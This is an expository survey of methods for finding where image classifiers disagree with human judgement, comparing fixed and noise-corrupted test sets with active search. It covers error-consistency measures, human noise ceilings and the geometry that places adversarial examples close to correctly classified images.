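# Finding where classifiers disagree with human judgement: active search compared with fixed test sets

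## What a failure region is and why a test set can miss it

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each e-mail as spam or legitimate. Most classifiers today learn from examples that people have labelled. Developers then usually test the classifier on a second set of labelled examples and measure its accuracy, the share of examples on which it agrees with the people. A classifier can score close to 100% on this test set and still disagree with people on whole kinds of input that the set does not contain. Researchers look for these disagreements either by scoring the classifier on a sample of inputs or by searching for inputs that it gets wrong.

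*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. The filter labels each page hateful or benign. The human label is the one people give the same page when they read it. The error set is all inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the human label. Here it consists of the benign pages the filter blocks and the hateful pages it lets through, including pages nobody has written yet.

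If the developers trained the filter mostly on racist and antisemitic pages, it may let through nearly every page that expresses hatred of people with dwarfism, a real case that Attenberg and colleagues mention. Those pages form a failure region, which is a part of the error set that someone can describe in words or that is connected, meaning that one can move from error to error in small steps without meeting a correct answer. The developers learn little from a single misread page, but they can use a failure region to predict which pages the filter will get wrong next and decide what to add to the training data.

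Checking pages at random is a slow way to find such a region. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, and far fewer contain hatred of one particular unusual target. If the filter is right 95% of the time on hateful and benign pages alike, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and will also find about 1,000 benign pages that it wrongly blocked.

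### Origins

The idea of a failure region comes from software testing. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, studied the parts of a program's input space that make it fail. A draft by the two, included in Knight's (1987) progress report to NASA, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, had already named these parts "failure regions" and described them by volume, shape and distribution. Ammann and Knight mapped slices through two such regions in student programs that processed radar tracks. At the resolution of the scan, neither region contained any correct answers, but they differed greatly in size. A grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough for one, while the other needed steps of 0.000001.

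Attenberg and colleagues adopted the phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases in which a predictive model is confident and wrong. Ordinary checking tends to miss these. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, from Google Research, gives the example of a photograph that may show a cat, where a person verifies the label only if the model is unsure. When Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to hunt for pages that would fool the hate-speech filter, 27% of the submitted pages did so. Reviewers found errors in only 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the filter's confidence scores. Two years later Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to find hardly visible changes that make a classifier get an image wrong, and named the changed images "adversarial examples".

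### Sampling, noise and search

A static test set is a fixed collection of labelled inputs that someone chose before examining the classifier. Noise-based evaluation alters inputs at random, without regard to the classifier, for example with blur or Gaussian noise (a small random amount added to each pixel). Active search looks for errors by using the classifier's responses to choose the next input. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares fixed tests to standardised exams and its own search procedure to an interview, where the examiner can press on a weak point.

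A network can classify images correctly under random noise and still fail on smaller changes found by search. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, but changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058, caused an error on every one. Most directions away from an image are harmless, and random noise almost always moves the image in one of those. The search used the network's prediction error to find a harmful direction.

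### Error probability, distance and extent

Three measures of a classifier's failures are easy to confuse. The first is the probability of an error on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, write this as μ(E), where E is the set of errors. The second is the average distance from such an input to the nearest error, which they write as d(E). The third is the number and size of distinct failure regions, since the errors may lie in one large block or in thousands of small patches. A static test set gives an estimate of μ(E) but does not directly measure the other two.

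*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes an artificial classifier that decides whether a number is positive or negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational number, or fraction. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so μ(E) is zero and random testing will never expose a mistake. Yet every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so d(E) is also zero. The errors are infinitely many separate points that don't form a region.

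Gilmer and colleagues found something similar in a real network, which they trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search along the surface of the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The effect depends on the number of dimensions, since the same kind of network made no errors on the two-dimensional version.

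Error probability also gives rare inputs very little weight, however serious the consequences of getting them wrong. Shu and colleagues imagine a driving test set with a million images of ordinary road and one image of a baby in front of the car. A policy of always driving on would get only the baby image wrong, so it would rank near the top by error rate.

Software testers have long treated the extent of failures separately from their frequency. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) distinguishes a program's failure rate, the proportion of all possible inputs that make it fail, from its failure pattern, the shape and location of those inputs. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes the usual patterns: compact blocks, long narrow strips, and scattered points. Blocks and strips seem to be more common than points in conventional software. Learned classifiers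 may not fail in the same way, but in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that classifier errors usually lie in connected regions. They proposed a method that starts from one error and works outward, testing neighbouring inputs.

Counting failure regions is also difficult because the count depends on where one draws the borders. *ProbeLLM* (2026) compares an automated search for language model failures with static benchmarks. The search found many more clusters of failures than the benchmarks did, and few clusters contained failures from both sources. The search's clusters were also much smaller on average, so some of the difference in number may come from finer division, which makes the small overlap more informative than the count.

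### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a classifier gets all n items of a test right, and the items are independent draws from the inputs it will meet in use. If its true error probability is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

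Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule after a series of operations without complications. For a classifier with no failures on 10,000 independent items, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. The same formula gives the test size needed for a given target. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that, for critical fields such as amounts of money, putting the upper bound below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 items with no errors.

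Suppose one input in a million falls in a failure region. The chance that a test set of 10,000 random items contains none of these inputs is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, yet a filter that handles a billion pages will process about a thousand of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one in the test set, people would have to label about three million random items. Finding one would show the developers an error, but not that nearby inputs fail too.

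A test set does little better when there are many such regions. If there are a hundred, each with a probability of one in a million, the total error probability is one in 10,000. A test of 10,000 items misses all hundred regions about 37% of the time, and when it does find errors, they usually come from only one region.

These figures assume that test items are independent and representative of what users send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains what happens when these assumptions fail. Tests often include many variants of one item, and a classifier that gets one variant right tends to get the others right. With 25 variants per item and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 10,000 items carry roughly as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound loosens to about 1 in 1,000. The bound also covers only the distribution that the testers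 sampled. If users often send inputs that the test almost never includes, a clean result places no limit on the error rate those users will see.

The 3/n rule also doesn't apply to active search. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries a hundred inputs, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A search that finds no failures in 10,000 steps may well be good evidence, but its strength depends on how often the same procedure finds faults in classifiers known to have them. Estimating very small failure rates by search requires special methods.

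### Valid inputs and preserved labels

Often an input has no correct human label, though the discussion so far has assumed one. For example, an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will still name an animal, and any animal it names will be wrong. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines a valid input as one that a person can confidently label from the task's own list. Validity differs from realism, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look quite unreal and still be plainly a dog.

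Search methods usually begin with an input whose label is known and then change it. They rely on label preservation, which means that people would still give the altered input its original label. Without it, the search may report an error where the classifier has correctly read a changed image. Riccio and Tonella checked this with 220 human assessors and five tools that generate test inputs. One tool, Sinvad, started from house-number photographs of the digit 5. Where two assessors agreed, they recognised a digit in 90% of its images, but they still saw a 5 in only 9% of these valid images, so very few were confirmed errors. On a harder task with everyday objects, the two assessors agreed on only about half of Sinvad's images.

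### When people disagree

People give different answers even on valid inputs. A classifier makes the same prediction whoever the human judge is, so even an ideal model could not agree with everyone, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) points out for models of face perception. The human noise ceiling, which measures how well other people's answers predict one person's answers, is the practical upper limit on a model's agreement with people.

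In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people saw the same pairs of sentences and chose one from each pair. The researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine, and the average success of these predictions gave a lower bound on the ceiling. Including the person's own vote gave the upper bound. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) applies the same leave-one-out idea to image recognition, and holds that a model that captured human judgement should do at least as well as the lower bound. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses the human majority vote in place of a model's predictions.

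The ceiling can considerably change how we interpret a score. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a classifier's estimates of how safe images looked correlated at 0.258 with the average human rating. Disagreement among the raters limited the highest attainable correlation to 0.737, so the classifier reached 35% of the ceiling. This disagreement explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, but most of it is due to the classifier. The ceiling also depends on the number of raters. Based on the reliability of a single rating, it would have been about 0.37 with one rating per image.

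A noise ceiling is an average, however, and two classifiers can reach it while making very different errors. Suppose people match the majority of their peers on 95% of images, and so do both classifiers. One classifier may depart from the majority only on blurred or ambiguous images, where people were also split. The other may get those right but fail on a group of clear images that every person labels the same way. Only the second has a failure region in any useful sense, and detecting it requires the human answers for each image.

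## Fixed and noise-corrupted test sets scored against human observers

Few test sets record how several people answered each item. ImageNet, the best-known static test set for image classifiers, has 50,000 validation photographs, each with a single label from a list of 1,000 classes. Researchers usually treat that label as the human answer, but people who look at the photographs again often disagree with it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected five human judgements on every label proposed for a photograph. It kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and found no acceptable label for the other 3,163. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the set more thoroughly and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the list.

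With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models (chatbots that also accept images). Conventional classifiers learn from labels like ImageNet's, so they have probably picked up some of the mistakes in those labels.

Labels also depend on what the annotators are shown. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators reviewed 2,972 difficult photographs. For each one they saw the original label, a label from an earlier correction, and the predictions of two models, in random order and with the sources hidden. GPT-4o, one of the two models, matched the earlier corrections on 34% of the photographs and the new labels on 55%. The annotators accepted its answer, alone or alongside the earlier label, on about half of the photographs, so many of its apparent errors were errors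 in the labels. The 55% may be slightly too high, since people may accept a suggestion they would never have made themselves.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes how Shankar and colleagues measured human accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images and had five experts review the answers of people and models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows their scoring rules, which drop problematic images, accept any answer that reviewers marked as correct or unclear, and give every class equal weight.

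A fresh sample can change the score too. In 2019 Recht and colleagues published ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and models trained on ImageNet scored 11–14% lower on it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to photographs with several correct labels, rather than to a failure to cope with new images. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that nearly half of ImageNetV2 has two or more correct labels. The 36 models in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 72% on the whole set and 23% on the images kept by a difficulty filter.

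All these scores count errors. They don't show whether a model goes wrong on the same images as people do.

### The same altered images for people and models

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 answers from 90 participants on 17 sets of altered images and ran 52 models on the same images. Five sets change the style of the picture: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of an artwork, and "cue conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve apply a distortion such as blur, random noise, low contrast, rotation or false colours, most of them at several strengths. Nobody chose an image because a particular model had failed on it, so this is a static test and, for the distorted images, a noise-based evaluation.

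The participants sat in a dark room and saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The researchers avoided ImageNet's 1,000 classes because most people cannot name a hundred breeds of dog. To make the models' answers comparable, they averaged each model's probabilities over the ImageNet classes in each category. Between four and ten people judged each set, and they all saw the same images. The researchers excluded from the scores any distortion strength at which people averaged less than 20% correct, because guessing alone gives about 6% and most images that distorted are no longer valid inputs.

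Noisy Student, a classifier trained on 300 million images, averaged 83% accuracy, and the best vision transformer (a newer type of network) averaged 73%. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report a human average of 72% in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. The best models beat people on twelve of the test sets, but people were more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. The amount of training data affected accuracy more than the type of network did.

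Two features of the design favour the models. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to view each image. According to Wolff and colleagues, the benchmark also uses photographs from ImageNet's training set, so many of the models had already trained on the undistorted originals.

### Error consistency

Suppose a person and a model each get 95% of the images right. They must then agree on at least 90% of them, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, even if they never share a single error. Error consistency corrects for this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer was right:

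κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

For example, take a person who is right on 80% of the images and a model that is right on 90%, with an observed agreement of 0.80. Then

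p_exp = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

In a set of 1,000 images, these figures mean that the person and the model are both right on 750 and both wrong on 50. The person alone is wrong on 150, and the model alone on 50. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only about 20 mistakes, so some images are harder for both, but the person got half of the model's errors right.

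On the 17 sets, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.43. Of the 52 models, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had the highest κ with people, at 0.28. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, was near the bottom at 0.17. Its raw agreement with people was the highest of any model, at 76%, but mainly because both were right so often.

On the five test sets where people outperformed the models, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like.

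The models agreed with each other much more than with people. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two older networks with different designs, had a κ of 0.74 on sketches. Training data seems to explain much of this agreement. When Geirhos and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-50 with one trained on stylised pictures, κ fell to 0.44 on sketches and to 0.10 on edge drawings. Agreement among models trained on similar data is therefore weak evidence that people would give the same answer.

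### How precise the scores are

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, pointed out that earlier studies had reported κ without error bars. They calculated these by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew the same number of trials at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, recomputed κ each time, and took the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the difference that Geirhos and colleagues had found between people and machines. Single conditions in the benchmark have between 160 and 640 images each, and most have no more than 400, though the averages over all conditions are more stable.

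When Klein and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 results, they still found that people agree with each other more than any of the models agrees with people. The ranking of the models was less certain. Each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, although about 94% of model pairs kept their order in an average bootstrap round. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the brain, any of the top ten after the leader could have been the second best at matching human errors. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each classifier on at least 1,000 trials, using images on which accuracy is around 75%.

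A more awkward problem is that κ depends on accuracy. Two classifiers with different accuracies can't make all their errors on the same images, so κ cannot reach 1. In the example above, its maximum is 0.62. If a person is right on half of the images and a model on 95%, the maximum is 0.10. A model that makes no errors has a κ of 0 with every human observer. A model can therefore have a low κ because it is more accurate than people, not because it fails on images they classify correctly.

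Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a model and a person often do not, which favours a higher κ between people. This must explain some of the gap in the 2021 results, but probably not all of it, because CLIP's average accuracy of 71% is almost the same as the human average and its κ is still well below 0.43. Similar averages can, though, hide large differences on individual distortions.

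Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tried to avoid the problem with a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they worked out how strongly a network's internal activity favoured one over the other on each image, and did the same with brain recordings from two monkeys. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys, but averaged only 0.29 between 43 networks and the monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to match the monkeys less well. Two monkeys are a small sample and the study involved no human labels, but it suggests that the gap is more than a by-product of κ.

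### Newer models on the same human data

Wolff and colleagues ran newer models on the 2021 images. The highest published κ at the time was 0.31, from Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier. Some researchers thought Imagen scored highest because generating images requires a more human-like grasp of them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the images before giving them to an ordinary classifier, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with no further training.

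| Classifier | Accuracy | κ with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.72 | 0.43 | Wolff and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.21 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Noisy Student | 0.83 | 0.17 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.71 | 0.28 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 0.80 | 0.26 | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.31 | Wolff and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.78 | 0.28 | Wolff and colleagues |
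| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.72 | 0.37 | Wolff and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP, fitted filter | 0.73 | 0.38 | Wolff and colleagues |

The last row needs some caution because the researchers fitted that filter to the benchmark's own images and human answers, holding none back for testing. They also chose the amount of blur by trying several on the benchmark. However, a filter based on older measurements of what the human eye can resolve in 200 milliseconds gave almost the same result, 0.365. Part of the disagreement between people and models therefore seems to come from fine detail that the models used but the participants could not see in the time they had. The blur also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which by itself raises the limit on κ.

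The size of the remaining gap depends on the human noise ceiling, and the sources differ on its value. Wolff and colleagues give the average κ between people as 0.43, while Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, give about 0.39 for the same benchmark. By the second figure, the blurred model agrees with people almost as much as they agree with each other. But a model can exceed the average agreement between two people by following the majority and avoiding individual errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible κ on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ falls to zero.

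A single average also mixes easy and hard images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) regrouped the same human data by how much each distortion lowered human accuracy. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks (the older type, such as ResNet) made more human-like errors than vision transformers. Under strong distortion the order reversed, and with heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero. CLIP and BLIP, which combine images and language, did well in both ranges. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, although Xu and colleagues did not test the blurring method.

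Some studies compare uncertainty as well as errors. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) tested whether networks were unsure about the images on which people disagreed, using three sets with several human labels per image. With standard training, the correlation was at most 0.35, and it was close to zero on one of the sets. Training on the spread of human answers instead of a single label raised the highest correlation to 0.47. The study covered only ResNets. Two of the sets had just four to six judgements per image, so noise in the human figures must explain part of the low correlation.

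### When a fixed set becomes too easy

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was for years the standard test of robustness to noise. It applies blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. These distortions were new to models trained only on clean photographs, but recent models train on huge collections of web images, where blur and compression damage are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found close matches for the ImageNet-C distortions in one such collection, and recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. A good score may now mean only that the training data contained similar images.

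Li and colleagues therefore made six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. Participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, so the objection that people in the 2021 study had too little time largely doesn't apply here. The best models still matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three. People stayed ahead on the strongest version of one distortion, which cuts the picture into bent vertical lines. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021, even though the models had become much more accurate.

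People still do much better than models on other images, at least models from 2025. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tests multimodal models on visual illusions and anomalies. People averaged 93.3%, and the best listed model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.2%. Whether machines have caught up with human vision therefore depends heavily on which images the testers chose.

### Inputs that the sampling leaves out

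With enough trials, a fixed test set can be used to estimate the average agreement between a classifier and people on the kind of input it samples, with an interval around the estimate. If the set includes human answers for each image, researchers can also identify the images that only the classifier got wrong, such as the 50 in the worked example, and check whether they form a failure region.

The average doesn't measure performance on inputs that the sampling is very unlikely to produce. Each of the 17 sets from 2021 applies one main alteration, so a sketch turned on its side never appears. One of Li and colleagues' models classified 99.8% of clean photographs correctly but only 24.6% of those covered in stickers. After further training on the new distortions, it got 67.4% of the sticker images right and 99.2% of the clean ones. Anyone comparing the two versions only on clean photographs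 would have found them almost equal, and might have chosen the original, which did much worse on sticker images.

Random noise also seldom produces the small changes that a search finds, although the error rate under noise carries some information about how close the nearest error is. Geirhos and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and four versions that had also trained on small harmful changes found by search, to make them more resistant. The most strongly trained version averaged 50.1% accuracy on the altered images, compared with 54.5% for the ordinary one, and did especially badly on rotated images. But it agreed with people more, with a κ of 0.24 compared with 0.18. Resistance to search, accuracy under random distortion and agreement with people can therefore move in different directions, so each needs its own test.

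## Why errors can lie close to inputs that are classified correctly

Errors under random noise are mathematically connected to the small error-causing changes that a search finds. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier sometimes fails on a noisy copy of an image, it will probably also fail after a far smaller change to the original.

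In this argument, an image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so they are points in 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values, which here run from 0 to 1. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's label changes.

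### The formula for a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat. Every point on the image's side gets the right label and every point beyond is an error, so the error set is a half-space. Suppose also that the noise and the small change both preserve the human label. Then

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each value, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(μ), is the value below which the variable falls with probability μ. When μ is under one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the minus sign makes d positive.

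Only the component of the noise pointing directly towards the boundary determines whether a noisy copy is an error. In any number of dimensions, this component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The copy is an error if the component exceeds d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

Ford and colleagues take the example of a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. Noise in each of the image's n values adds about σ² to the squared distance, so a typical noisy copy lies σ√n away, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The gap is this large because noise in a high-dimensional space moves the image far overall but very little in any one direction.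 In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error.

Lowering the error rate pushes the nearest error away only slowly:

| Error rate under noise (μ) | Distance to nearest error (σ = 0.1) | Chance that 10,000 noisy copies show no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | over 99.99% |

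If a classifier gets one in a million noisy copies of an input wrong, a test on 10,000 copies will almost certainly find no errors, even though there is an error less than a tenth as far from the original input as a typical copy. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be at a distance of more than 5 from the input.

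The formula also explains the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which noise with σ = 0.1 caused no errors but search always found one. The average change made by search corresponds to a distance of about 1.6. A flat boundary at that distance would give an error rate below 10⁻⁵⁰ under this noise, so no feasible number of noisy copies would have revealed an error.

### Boundaries of any shape

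Real decision boundaries are not exactly flat. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a weaker result that holds for any shape. Of all error sets with the same probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space keeps the noisy points as far from errors as possible. If x is a noisy copy, E is the error set and d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error, then for any distance ε

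P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least 95% of noisy copies lie within 0.4 of an error. Setting the left side to one half shows that the median distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before, so at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design or training.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. A classifier could be right about every input within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every input farther away. It would then misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, and a typical copy would be only 0.17 from an error, but the nearest error to the clean image would be 5.71 away. Conversely, a tiny region of errors right beside the clean image would have almost no effect on the error rate under noise.

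The study of concentric spheres by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, also published as *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), had already proved a similar limit for points on a sphere. The limit is reached when the errors form a cap, the piece sliced off by a flat cut, and the trained networks came close to it.

Some researchers went further and argued that errors on clean images already make nearby errors unavoidable, because natural images are packed closely enough for the same geometry to apply. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested this on real image sets and concluded that such packing is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used a better method and reached a stronger result. It found a set containing about 5% of CIFAR-10 images such that only 6.3% of images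 were in the set or could be moved into it by changing each value by up to 8/255. A classifier that erred only on this set could therefore, in principle, resist such changes on more than 93% of images. Nobody knows whether a network could learn that classifier, but the result shows that an ordinary test error doesn't force most images to have an error nearby. The argument by Ford and colleagues avoids this objection because it starts from errors under noise.

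### How closely real networks follow the formula

To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each classifier misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies. They then looked for the error nearest to the clean image with a gradient-based search, which chooses each change by calculating how it would affect the network's output. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained in the ordinary way or on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network given adversarial training, which adds harmful changes found by search to the training data. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than predicted. A search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter than those measured.

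The predicted and measured distances agree less closely for single images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A prediction based on one wrong label can therefore greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. For a CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081 and a measured one of 0.159, although their stated error rate of 0.21% implies a prediction of 0.11.

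In all five networks, the distance from noisy copies of an image to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows for the network's error rate under noise. The measurements used 1,000 noisy copies of each image. No other shape of boundary with the same error rate could have kept the errors much further from the noisy copies.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 images in up to 50 perpendicular directions. With ordinary training, a change of length 0.25 in the most harmful direction cut accuracy from 95% to 2%. A change of the same length in the tenth most harmful direction cut it to 10%. Errors therefore lie close to an image in many directions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they were isolated points. Adversarial training moved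 the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter.

These measurements also show that the boundary must be curved, or that there must be several boundaries. If there were only one flat boundary, and the search had found its nearest point exactly, no direction at right angles to the first would meet it. The formula isn't very sensitive to this. With 50 flat boundaries, all equally far away and at right angles to each other, a 1% error rate would put the nearest error only about one and a half times as far away as the formula predicts.

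One clear exception to this pattern was an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small changes better than an ordinary classifier but was less accurate under noise (78.2% compared with 96.9% at σ = 0.3). It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones and makes its decision boundary far from flat.

### Why people find the errors obvious

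The geometry explains why errors lie close to correctly classified inputs, but not why people see them as blatant mistakes. A boundary can lie close to an image because the image is ambiguous, in which case a small change could reasonably alter the label. Kindermans and Staats (2022) investigated this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct label and difficulty of every image.

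Kindermans and Staats trained a network to decide whether the curve in a drawing crosses itself. A computer program draws each curve from a list of settings. They estimated how far each drawing was from the true boundary between the two classes by adjusting the settings until the correct label changed. Their training set had 66 million drawings, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet's, and the network classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly.

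The classifier's ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases. 53% of the drawings it got wrong were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of drawings in general. The crossing was difficult to see in many of them. Kindermans and Staats then searched for harmful pixel changes that were very hard to notice, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. These errors appeared at almost any distance from the true boundary, including on curves with large, obvious crossings.

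Next they restricted the search to the data manifold, the set of images that the drawing program can produce. The search now changed the program's settings instead of the pixels, and the researchers recalculated the correct label after each change. Accuracy stayed at 94.8% even for the most harmful size of change, so the restriction removed more than 90% of the errors that the search had caused. The remaining errors tended to be on harder drawings. So most of the blatant errors were on images that the program would never draw, such as a normal curve with a faint pattern over the whole picture.

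Training on noisy drawings had a similar effect. Noise widens the range of images the network learns from to include slightly altered drawings. After this training, accuracy under the original pixel search was 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly close to the true boundary.

The experiment has two important limits. First, the labels came from a calculation, and the researchers judged by eye which drawings would be hard for people, without testing anyone. Second, the task had nearly unlimited data and perfect labels. Training on noise helped much less when Ford and colleagues tried it on photographs. For photographs, nobody can say exactly which images belong to the manifold, so a search restricted to realistic images has to rely on a learned approximation of it.

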